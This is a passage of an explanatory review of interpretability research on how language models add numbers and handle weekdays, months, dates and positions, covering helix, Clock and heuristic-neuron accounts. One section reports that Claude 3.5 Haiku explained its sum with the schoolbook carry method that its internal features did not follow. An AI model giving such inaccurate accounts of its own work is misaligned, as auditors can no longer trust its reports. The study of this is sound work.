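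On paper, 7 + 5 gives 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. On the model's 10-circle, the sum goes past the starting point and lands on 2. The model needs no separate step to carry the 1, because the 100-circle adds the full numbers rather than individual digits.

As with 17, the small circles determine the last digit, here 2, but they can't distinguish 82 from 12 or 92. The 100-circle can. Numbers ending in 2 are 36° apart on it, so the nearest one is still 82 if the angle is off by less than 18°. For example, an angle 10° too small corresponds to about 79, which is closer to 82 than to 72. Without the small circles, the angle on the 100-circle would have to be accurate to within 1.8°.

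The same division of labour appears in the scores for the possible answers. Suppose that each circle gives a candidate c the score cos(2π(82 − c)/T), as in the Clock algorithm, and that all four circles count equally:

| Candidate c | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 81 or 83 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 72 or 92 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
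| 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 182 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The neighbouring numbers 81 and 83 score lower than the right answer, 82, mainly because they are odd. The next-highest scores below 100 belong to 72 and 92, and GPT-J's wrong answers are most often off by 10. The circles give 182 the same score as 82 because the two are exactly one full turn apart on the largest circle, so the model needs the straight line or a wave with a longer period to rule out 182. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a period of 200 was common in how GPT-J's neurons affect the scores, and suggest that it may separate numbers below 100 from those above.

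Real models are less regular than this table. Individual neurons in GPT-J raise and lower the scores periodically, but simple sine and cosine waves don't describe their effects well.

### Why not just use the straight line?

The helix includes a component that grows with the number, so a model could add two numbers by adding these components. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that this would be too sensitive to noise. If the possible sums from 0 to 198 are spaced evenly along a line, neighbours are only about 0.5% of its length apart. Neighbours on the 10-circle are a tenth of a turn apart, so a much less precise representation still gives the right last digit.

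To test the conjecture, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. The line fit closely, explaining 99.7% of the variance (R² = 0.997). They then added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on the line and choosing the closest number. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

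A rough calculation shows why such a good fit is still too imprecise for addition. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, unexplained variance of 0.3% corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6. Adding two numbers with independent errors of that size gives a typical error of about 2.2, but the error must be below 0.5 for the sum to round to the right answer. If the errors follow a bell curve, the sum rounds correctly about 18% of the time.

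GPT-2-XL provides similar evidence. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave with period 2, the model's answers were correctly odd or even 99.6% of the time. When they kept only the wave with period 520, the model gave the exact answer less than 4% of the time, and its errors formed a bell curve around the correct answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call their results preliminary. They compared one straight line with the whole of GPT-J, but didn't test whether a set of circles withstands the same noise better than a line does. Their results show that this line isn't precise enough, but not that training produced the circles because they resist noise.

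### Four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J, which has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. They chose it because its MLPs have a simpler design than Llama's. They divide the calculation into four stages:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens. The helix formula fits much better after layer 0 than before it, so the first layer does part of this work.
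2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token, where the model has to produce the answer.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

For 37 + 45, the activation at the last token should therefore come to resemble the helix for 82. It does, and at some layers the nine-value helix for a + b accounted for the model's behaviour better than 27 principal components did.

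Kantamneni and Tegmark used path patching to distinguish the third stage from the fourth. This method separates a component's direct effect on the scores from its effect through later layers. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 affected the scores mostly through later layers, and the a + b helix fit their outputs increasingly well. From layer 19 on, the fit got worse and the direct effect grew. Eleven of the 28 MLPs accounted for 95% of the MLPs' total effect.

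Attention heads play a smaller part. Patching 20 of the 448 heads achieved 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the helices for a and b to the last token. Five, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, pass the a + b helix on to the scores. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both and may help construct the sum. The 20 heads kept almost 80% of their effect when the researchers restricted each one to the helices expected for its category.

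They also examined individual neurons. GPT-J has 16,384 neurons in each layer, too many to patch one by one, so they estimated each neuron's importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change. They kept the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to their average values. The model still completed 80% of the prompts correctly.

The inputs to these neurons rose and fell periodically with a, b and a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each one with a formula built from the same parts as the helix:

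N(a, b) = Σ_t [ c_t · t + Σ_T c_(T,t) · cos(2π(t − d_(T,t))/T) ]

Here t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The coefficients c set the strength of each term, and d shifts each wave along the number line. The formula has 27 adjustable values per neuron. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with the formula's values, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. The formula relied mostly on a and b in the earlier layers and mostly on a + b from layer 19 on, which matches the stages found for whole MLPs. Other researchers interpret such neurons as a collection of shortcuts rather than parts of one algorithm.

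### The missing step

The third stage is the least well understood. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that certain MLPs receive helices for a and b and produce one for a + b, but they did not show how. They suspect that the MLPs use the angle-sum identities, as the Clock algorithm requires, but could not isolate that calculation. Pizza-like methods would also produce a point at the angle for a + b. Their claim that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm is therefore an inference from the MLPs' inputs and outputs.

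The evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition. The a + b helix fitted its last-token activations noticeably less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark think language models probably combine several algorithms, and suspect that Llama's gated MLPs make it more likely to use different ones.

A gated neuron multiplies two readings of its input. If h is the activation, the neuron's output is

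SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

where g and u are two lists of weights and SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses most negative values. The neuron then adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by this output. Such a neuron can therefore multiply something about a by something about b, which the angle-sum identities need.

Feucht and colleagues examined these neurons in Llama in 2026. In layer 18, they found 28 neurons that contribute strongly to the sum, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that layer's MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods.

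The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. Each neuron contributes an arrow of fixed orientation, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points towards the answer. For 18 + 4 = 22, the arrows on the 10-circle add up to one that points to 2, at 72°. Goodfire describes this as solving several small addition problems in parallel.

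The 2-circle has two neurons, one active for even sums and one for odd sums. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two on questions about months, probability moved from the right answer to the months immediately before and after it. This supports the idea that the small circles separate numbers that are too close together on the large ones.

It is less clear whether the neurons multiply a by b as neatly as the Clock algorithm suggests. On questions about times and dates, about 17 of the 28 used one reading for the first input and the other reading for the second. On plain sums, both readings of every neuron responded to both numbers. The neurons could still be using the identities, because multiplying one mixture of a and b by another also produces terms that combine the two, but the calculation is harder to isolate.

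### Models that write one digit at a time

Kantamneni and Tegmark used only problems in which the two numbers and the answer each fit in a single token. They expected models that split numbers into digits, such as Gemma 2 9B, to need additional algorithms to combine the digits.

Juan and colleagues tested a newer model of this kind, Gemma 4 12B, in October 2026 and found the circles there too. At about layer 35 of 48, the activations at the last token before the answer begin to form a ring ordered by the last digit of the result. But steering along the circles made the intended number the top answer only about 5% of the time, which is near chance, compared with 52% in Llama 3.1 8B.

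Of the 22 directions that largely control Gemma's answer, nine determine the digit that the model is about to write. The other 13 have little effect on that digit but carry the rest of the number. Juan and colleagues showed this by combining activations from two sums. For example, they took the nine directions from a sum with the answer 52 and the 13 from a sum with the answer 57. The model wrote 5, the first digit of both answers, and in 77.6% of such cases its most probable next digit was the one from the second sum, here 7. Gemma therefore computes the second digit, at least in large part, before it writes the first. Ministral-3-14B, a model from a different family, showed the same delayed effect.

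## Do language models add by one algorithm or by many shortcuts?

Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret GPT-J's most important neurons as parts of a single calculation, the Clock algorithm. A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. They describe this bag as a large set of neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and pushes the answer a little in the right direction.

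### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues tested a model's components one at a time on problems that the model answered correctly, such as 226 − 68 = 158. They replaced each component's activation with its activation on a random other problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the probabilities shifted from the first problem's answer to the second's. A few attention heads, the first MLP and the MLPs in the second half of the network mattered most. When every other component's output was set to its average, these parts kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the correct answer's logit.

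The researchers then patched single neurons. In the later layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and so raises the score of 158. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder. A program matched a neuron to a pattern if the problems that activated the neuron most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the pattern covers. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one pattern. The researchers had spotted these patterns in plots, which they acknowledge as a source of bias.

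Deleting all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

To explain failures, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones matched more shortcuts on average, contrary to the researchers' first suspicion that they matched too few. The neurons' total push toward the right answer was, as one would expect, weaker on the wrong ones, but the average difference was too slight for an auditor to predict which sums will fail.

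The newest test of these neurons still uses Llama 3 models from 2024. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) wrote the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a core of neurons used for all three forms. For problems that Llama 3 8B solved as code or words but failed as symbols, they copied the activations of at most about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. But the successful run had already found the answer, so the copied activations may have just transferred that answer.

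Formats that share neurons can still differ in accuracy. On the same 2,520 multiplications, Llama 3 8B got 96.9% right when they were written as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems, so an auditor who tests one format can't assume the result holds for another.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for its MLPs that uses 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognizable concept. They then traced how the features influence each other as the model produces an answer.

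"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports two parallel paths for 36 + 59. On the approximate path, features that respond to numbers of about the right size activate a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

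The helix account splits addition in a similar way, but Lindsey and colleagues describe the last-digit step as looking up digit pairs in a memorized table, not as adding angles.

The same lookup feature is active in text that doesn't look like an arithmetic problem. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the publication year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

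Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens, but the features behind its answer were the same as before. They point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data, and learns to do them by a different process.

The steps a model gives are therefore not a record of its computation. An auditor can check whether they are valid arithmetic, but valid steps don't show that the model followed them or that it will get the next sum right. In this case, Claude wrote the explanation after the answer. If a model writes its steps first, they become part of its input, and it may or may not use them.

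The two-path account is simplified. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the substitute model captures the original imperfectly.

### Digits or whole values?

Shortcuts that respond to particular numbers depend on how the model represents those numbers. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argued that models represent them along a straight line. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, to read the logarithm of numbers with two to ten digits. The readings correlated closely with the true values, but fewer than half came within 1%. Shifting Mistral's activations along the probe's direction increased its answer in up to 73% of cases, counting increases of any size. The linear representation therefore seems to encode a number's rough size,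 but these results don't explain how the models compute exact sums.

Levy and Geva (2025) found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. A model that added approximate magnitudes would more often miss by 1 or 2. They then trained a separate circular probe for each decimal digit. Together, these probes recovered every digit for 91% of unseen numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, while a single circular probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

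Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should add 5 to it, wrapping around after 9, so moving the 7 in 375 should change the model's answer to 375 + 0 from 375 to 325. Levy and Geva got the exact answer they intended in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with less than 1% when they shifted the digit's representation along a straight line. The digit circles influence the answer, but the model probably also represents the number in other ways.

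These probes don't prove that the model has a separate code for the tens digit. On the 100-circle, the numbers from 70 to 79 cover an arc of 32.4°. A linear probe can rotate the circle so that no number is more than 16.2° from the position of its tens digit, and it takes an error of 18° to misread the digit, so the 100-circle alone would be enough to read the tens digit perfectly. Half a turn on the 100-circle also changes 375 to 325.

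Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that handle one column of a sum. They gave the model 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the columns are independent, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, swaps gave exactly the intended answer for 51% of sums when they targeted the units neurons, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 15% to 33.5%. The swaps were also far from precise, since about 60% of the neurons in each MLP layer of the 8B model belonged to one of the three groups.

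Baeumel and colleagues saw the kinds of pattern Nikankin and colleagues had described among the highest-scoring neurons. A neuron that responded to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one that responded to even results belonged to the units group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts may be fragments of digit-by-digit addition, although they inspected only a small sample.

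### Why multiplication is hard to learn

The difference between partial rules and a complete method is clearer in multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. With standard training, the network got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the full products, and a twelve-layer network did no better.

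The same small network reached 100% when trained with implicit chain-of-thought. The training examples at first included the written intermediate steps, and the researchers removed a few more of them after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained.

The middle digits are the hard part. If a and b are the two numbers, with digits counted from the right starting at 0, then digit k of the product comes from a running total:

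ĉ_k = Σ a_i·b_j (over all i + j = k) + r_(k−1)

The digit is ĉ_k mod 10, and the carry r_k is ĉ_k divided by 10, rounded down. For 12 × 34, the totals are 2·4 = 8, then 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, then 1·3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. With four-digit numbers, a middle digit depends on many such products. The standard network learned the outer digits but not four of the middle ones.

In the successful network, first-layer attention heads each pick out a pair of digits and store information about their product at an earlier token. The second layer retrieves the products it needs for the next digit. The network also represents digits with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10. In a three-dimensional projection, the digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at one end and the odd digits at the other. In the final layer, these waves explained 99% of the variance across the ten digits, compared with about 56%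 for random values. Bai and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in the standard network.

This shows that the Fourier code was present when the network succeeded, but not that it caused the success. The evidence that the running total contributed is stronger. When Bai and colleagues also trained the network to predict that total, ĉ_k, it reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the difficulty comes from writing the problem as a single line of tokens. On a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and 321 parameters are enough. But language models normally read numbers as a line. Neither result sets a limit on what current large models can multiply.

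### Do the accounts conflict?

Some of the disagreement is about names. Take a neuron that is active, with value 1, only when the sum n leaves remainder 4 on division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a shortcut. But its activity is exactly a constant plus two waves:

1/5 + (2/5)·cos(2π(n − 4)/5) + (2/5)·cos(4π(n − 4)/5)

The waves have periods 5 and 2.5, both of which Zhou and colleagues had found in GPT-2-XL. Five such neurons, one for each remainder, can place the answer at the right angle on the 5-circle by each writing a different direction onto it. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B work together in much the same way. A neuron that fires on one remainder can therefore be part of a Fourier sum.

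The neuron labels support this reading for addition. Naganna and colleagues found that shared addition neurons in Llama 3 8B matched three properties of the result, a + b: 808 matched its digit patterns, 596 matched its residue and 387 matched its range. Some neurons are counted more than once.

Any pattern over a limited range of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, given enough waves. The claim that a model uses one algorithm is therefore meaningful only if a few periods are enough. The four-period formula for GPT-J's neurons didn't preserve all of the model's performance, so other patterns may also contribute. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism.

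The algorithm and heuristic explanations of addition aren't clearly separated. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists the helix as evidence for an algorithm and the waves in GPT-2-XL as evidence for heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that a model may contain both kinds of computation, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account as an open problem.

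### Which observations would separate them?

Deleting neurons doesn't show whether a model adds by one algorithm or by many shortcuts. If researchers remove the neurons for remainder 4, accuracy should fall most on sums with that remainder in either case.

A better test is to combine activations from two problems, only one of which has a carry. Baeumel and colleagues copied the activations of the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, which has a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578, which doesn't. The answer could become 572 if these neurons affected only the units digit, or 582 if they also produced the carry. Across 200 such pairs, answers without the carry gained much more probability than answers with it, and the researchers concluded that the model handles carries outside these neurons.

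The circles allow a more specific prediction. If the swap changes the last digit to 2 but leaves the 100-circle pointing at 78, the model should answer 582, because 82 is the number ending in 2 that is closest to 78. If the new last digit were 5, the closest would be 75, and the model should answer 575. If the digit neurons were fully independent, the tens digit would stay at 7 in both cases. Sorting the 200 pairs by the gap between the old and new last digits could therefore show which account fits better.

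Another test would be to fit a few waves to the neurons on some sums, then use those waves to predict which other sums the model gets wrong. The main experiments on both sides used problems that the models answered correctly, so they provide little evidence of whether the waves could predict errors.

Finding a single algorithm would help an auditor predict how a model adds numbers that nobody has tested. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes a rule of this general kind, that models look only one digit ahead for carries, which limits how accurately they can add several numbers.

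If a model relies on many separate shortcuts, an auditor has to check each range of numbers, each operation and each format. Sums of two whole numbers up to 999 make 500,500 problems in a single format, which a computer can run. Each extra digit multiplies the number of problems by about 100.

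## How do models work out weekdays, months and times?

Calendar questions are modular addition in everyday words. Six months after August is February because August is month 8, 8 + 6 = 14, and 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 12. A language model could answer such questions as small networks do, using a circle that fits the modulus. It would start at August on a ring of 12 months and move six steps forward. Researchers found such rings in 2024, but work from 2026 shows that at least one model doesn't do the addition on them.

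### Rings of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from only a few directions in a large dictionary. A circle takes up two dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder tends to cover it with many similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, separate groups placed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around circles. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

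To test whether models use the rings, the researchers wrote 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, although it has the rings too.

In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the researchers then moved the activation at the day or month word to another day's or month's place on the ring, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer scores almost as much as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. They also tried points inside and outside the ring in Mistral, and the model's answer depended on the point's angle.

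These experiments show that later layers read the starting day from the ring, but the model may not reach the answer by moving around the ring. A later layer could instead use the angle to look up a number for the day and then add in some other way.

### From August to 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues found in May 2026 that Llama 3.1 8B does roughly that. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and 24-hour times. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

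To locate the calculation, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions that carry one quantity, such as the starting month. If the columns of R are these directions, h_o is the activation from one prompt and h_c the activation from another, the patched activation is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Everything outside the chosen directions stays the same. Suppose the first prompt asks for two months after April and the second for six months after October. If the directions encode only the starting month, the model should now answer December, two months after October. The search adjusts R so that as many answers as possible match the predictions, and the researchers then test R on new pairs of prompts.

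For weekdays, changing the model's activations along eight directions was enough to change its answer. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting day gave the predicted answer 98.7% of the time, and swapping the number of days did so 98.5% of the time. Just after that MLP, swapping the answer itself worked 98.3% of the time. Months and hours followed the same pattern, so this MLP appears to combine the two inputs. However, a probe for the ring of days or months couldn't reliably find the answer on that ring at this token until layers 22 to 25.

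Layer 18 produces an ordinary sum. Feucht and colleagues took the activation from 6+8= and patched it into questions about months, expecting the model to answer February whatever the question was, because month 14 wraps around to month 2. This worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without the patch. For weekdays and hours, the corresponding patch worked at least 40% of the time.

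They also patched in the opposite direction, from month questions into plain addition prompts. When they patched in the activation from "six months after August", the model answered 14, the sum of 6 and 8 (August's number). The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Questions with the answer September produced 9 or 21, depending on the sum, so the model has not yet subtracted 12 at the point where the activation was taken.

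The 28 neurons in layer 18 that add plain numbers also work out weekdays, months and times. Switching them off roughly halved accuracy on all three calendar tasks. None of the neurons has a period of 7, 12 or 24.

Steering gives weaker support because the results varied between prompts, even with the number circles enlarged tenfold. Steering worked for most targets when the prompt asked for the month seven months after January, but largely failed when it asked for the month three months after January. Goodfire calls its account of the mechanism "compelling, but incomplete".

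### Right sum, wrong month

If the model counted around a ring, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. But accuracy depends heavily on whether the sum goes past the end of the cycle. Feucht and colleagues tested offsets of up to two cycles and sorted the questions by the sum, counting January and Monday as 1:

| Sum, for months | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
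| Up to 12 (first cycle) | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| 13 to 24 (second cycle) | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| 25 to 36 (third cycle) | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

For offsets of up to a year, the model's errors therefore all came from questions whose answer wraps past December, and it got about a third of those questions wrong.

Patching shows that when Llama 3.1 8B gets a month question wrong, it has usually added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. For example, it wrongly answers which month is twenty months after October. The answer is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 12. When researchers patched activations from wrongly answered month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. The other 37% needn't all be addition errors, since the patch sometimes fails on month questions in general.

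This is useful to an auditor because the model gets nearly all plain sums right, so a test of its addition would miss the problem. An auditor would do better to distrust this model's answer whenever the starting month's number plus the offset exceeds 12. Ordinary testing would also have revealed that rule, since the accuracies in the table come from the model's answers alone. Patching adds the reason for the errors, which suggests checking other tasks that end with a similar conversion. It doesn't show which sums above 12 will lead to wrong answers, because Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

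The conversion doesn't seem to be a general remainder step. The model does worse when asked directly for (a + b) mod 12 than when asked about months. Engels and colleagues had seen similar failures on explicit modular addition in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

Weekdays are harder to interpret because they have no standard numbering. Patching from weekday questions into addition problems gave sums 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. But steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, though they are confident it uses the addition neurons.

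Wording can affect accuracy even more than wrapping does. When a question mentioned a deadline a given number of days away, weekday accuracy fell from 92% to 41%. When it asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, month accuracy fell from 81% to 19%. The 28 neurons still contributed to the answers, but knowing about them would not have led anyone to expect such large drops.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

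The rings still carry the starting day or month, so someone inspecting a model might try to read it from them. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday could mean Monday night, or equal chances of the two days. In early evidence for such readings, Engels and colleagues found that putting "very early" before a weekday moved Mistral 7B's activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next.

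In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activations along this curve, probability shifted steadily from one day to the next. Moving them in a straight line between two days instead made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours.

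Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (October 2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, repeated the steering but started in layer 2, so that most of the network still had to process the change. This time the output moved in steps, barely changing near each weekday and changing quickly in between. They also measured how strongly a tiny change in layer 2 affects layer 28 at points across the ring's plane. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven weekdays and stayed low along lines running outwards from them, like the spokes of a wheel. They interpret this as seven separate states, and attribute the smooth result in layer 28 to that layer's closeness to the output.

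They tested time of day directly by filling in clock times and weekdays in sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}". The main direction for clock time was almost perpendicular to the weekday plane, at 88°. Changing the time moved activations around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next or previous day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along the direction outside the ring that separates late from early changed it by one to two hours.

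In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved straight towards the centre of the circle from one day's position as the odds became more even. It didn't move into the gap between the days either. At even odds, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain.

In ordinary web text, activations can land between the days, mostly because the preceding words shift the activations for all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six in turn, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter within each weekday from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius. Without this correction, an auditor could easily read the wrong day from the ring, and shouldn't interpret a point between two days as a time or a probability.

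The evidence for the spokes also has limitations. Part of the sensitivity pattern comes from the scores for the weekday names, although a weaker version remains without those scores. Low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a state that the model uses. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous quantities such as temperature or price.

### Real dates

Calculations with real dates rarely take just one addition and one conversion, because months have 28 to 31 days and leap years add a day to February. For example, 250 days after 1 July 2022 is 8 March 2023, but 250 days after 1 July 2023 is 7 March 2024. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions like these, or questions that count backwards or ask how far apart two months are.

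Studies of how models represent full dates have mostly used comparisons. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave models short texts about three people and asked questions such as who took a bus first. Dates in the year formed a circle, while other time expressions formed lines or clusters, and the shape could change with the question. Adding noise to the directions that carried these shapes made the answers worse, while the same noise in random directions had little effect. The models therefore rely on these directions to compare dates, but this is little evidence of how they would add 250 days to a date.

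For date addition itself, the evidence comes from models' answers. Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025), in *PRIMETIME*, separated two skills that most tests combine: reading a date in an unusual format, such as "2026/31/Mar, 19:34", and adding 250 days to a date in a standard format. A third task asked whether 250 days of preparation would fit between two dates. They tried eight or nine styles of prompt for each task, with 100 questions per style. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy for four models from 2025, all of which newer models have since replaced:

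| Model | Reading the format | Adding 250 days | Meeting the deadline (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89–98% | 88–97% | 60–86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–90% | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 70–92% | 67–85% | 50–99% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78–88% | 36–74% | 32–80% |

The ranges are wide, and the prompt that works best for one model can work badly for another. With a prompt that included examples and asked for written steps, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 68% to 95% when adding 250 days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 100% to 71%. The columns aren't directly comparable because guessing gets half of the deadline questions right and those questions used only dates from 2027 to 2036.

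When a model got the addition wrong, it typically missed by more than 100 days. Forgetting a leap day would cause an error of only one day, so leap years can't explain most of these failures. Some of the models wrote out intermediate steps, which spread their calculation over a series of passes through the network. The mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B covers one pass, so it might explain at most one of those steps.

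Date formats can cause errors before any arithmetic begins. *Date Fragments* (2025) describes a test of how splitting dates into tokens affects reasoning, with questions such as what date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. That date could be 5 April or 4 May, which are 29 days apart. The grading instructions in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) accept any valid reading of an ambiguous date. But in a contract or a prescription only one reading is right, and checking the arithmetic won't show whether the model chose it.

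Clock times are also irregular. On the night when clocks go forward, one minute after 1:59 can be 3:00. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), published in November, covers such cases, as well as time zones, business days, week numbers and intervals. On 500 realistic questions, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-5 nano got 73.2% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Four small open models scored between 10.2% and 28.0%, partly because they gave answers in the wrong format. Phi-4's score rose from 28% to 45% when the prompt specified the format, but GPT-5 nano's didn't improve, which suggests that most of GPT-5 nano's errors were about time rather than format.

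Typical errors included rounding Kathmandu's offset of 5 hours 45 minutes, choosing the wrong occurrence of the hour that repeats when clocks go back, and moving the wrong way across the date line. Most of these are failures to apply a rule, so a model can make them even if it adds perfectly.

Further training helps mainly on questions like those in the training set. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, fine-tuned open models scored 74.6% to 86.6% on new questions from the program that had generated their training data. On the realistic questions, the three models with valid results scored only 36.6% to 45.2%. Gaere and von Wangenheim saw a similar limit when they varied the number of days. A small Qwen 2.5 model learned to add 250 days with 100% accuracy from 50,000 examples. When the number ranged from 1 to 10,000, it reached only 12.3% after a million examples.

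## How do models keep track of position and count characters?

Models can read dates and numbers directly from the text, but a token doesn't indicate its position or how many characters it contains. Models need position to follow word order, and character counts to lay out tables or lines of fixed width. Researchers have found circular and helical encodings of both, although designers built some of them in.

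### Position circles that designers build in

Attention compares tokens by their content, so on its own it registers little about their order. The original transformer of 2017 therefore added a fixed list of sines and cosines to each token. For a token at position i and a list with d entries, *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) gives entries 2j and 2j + 1 as

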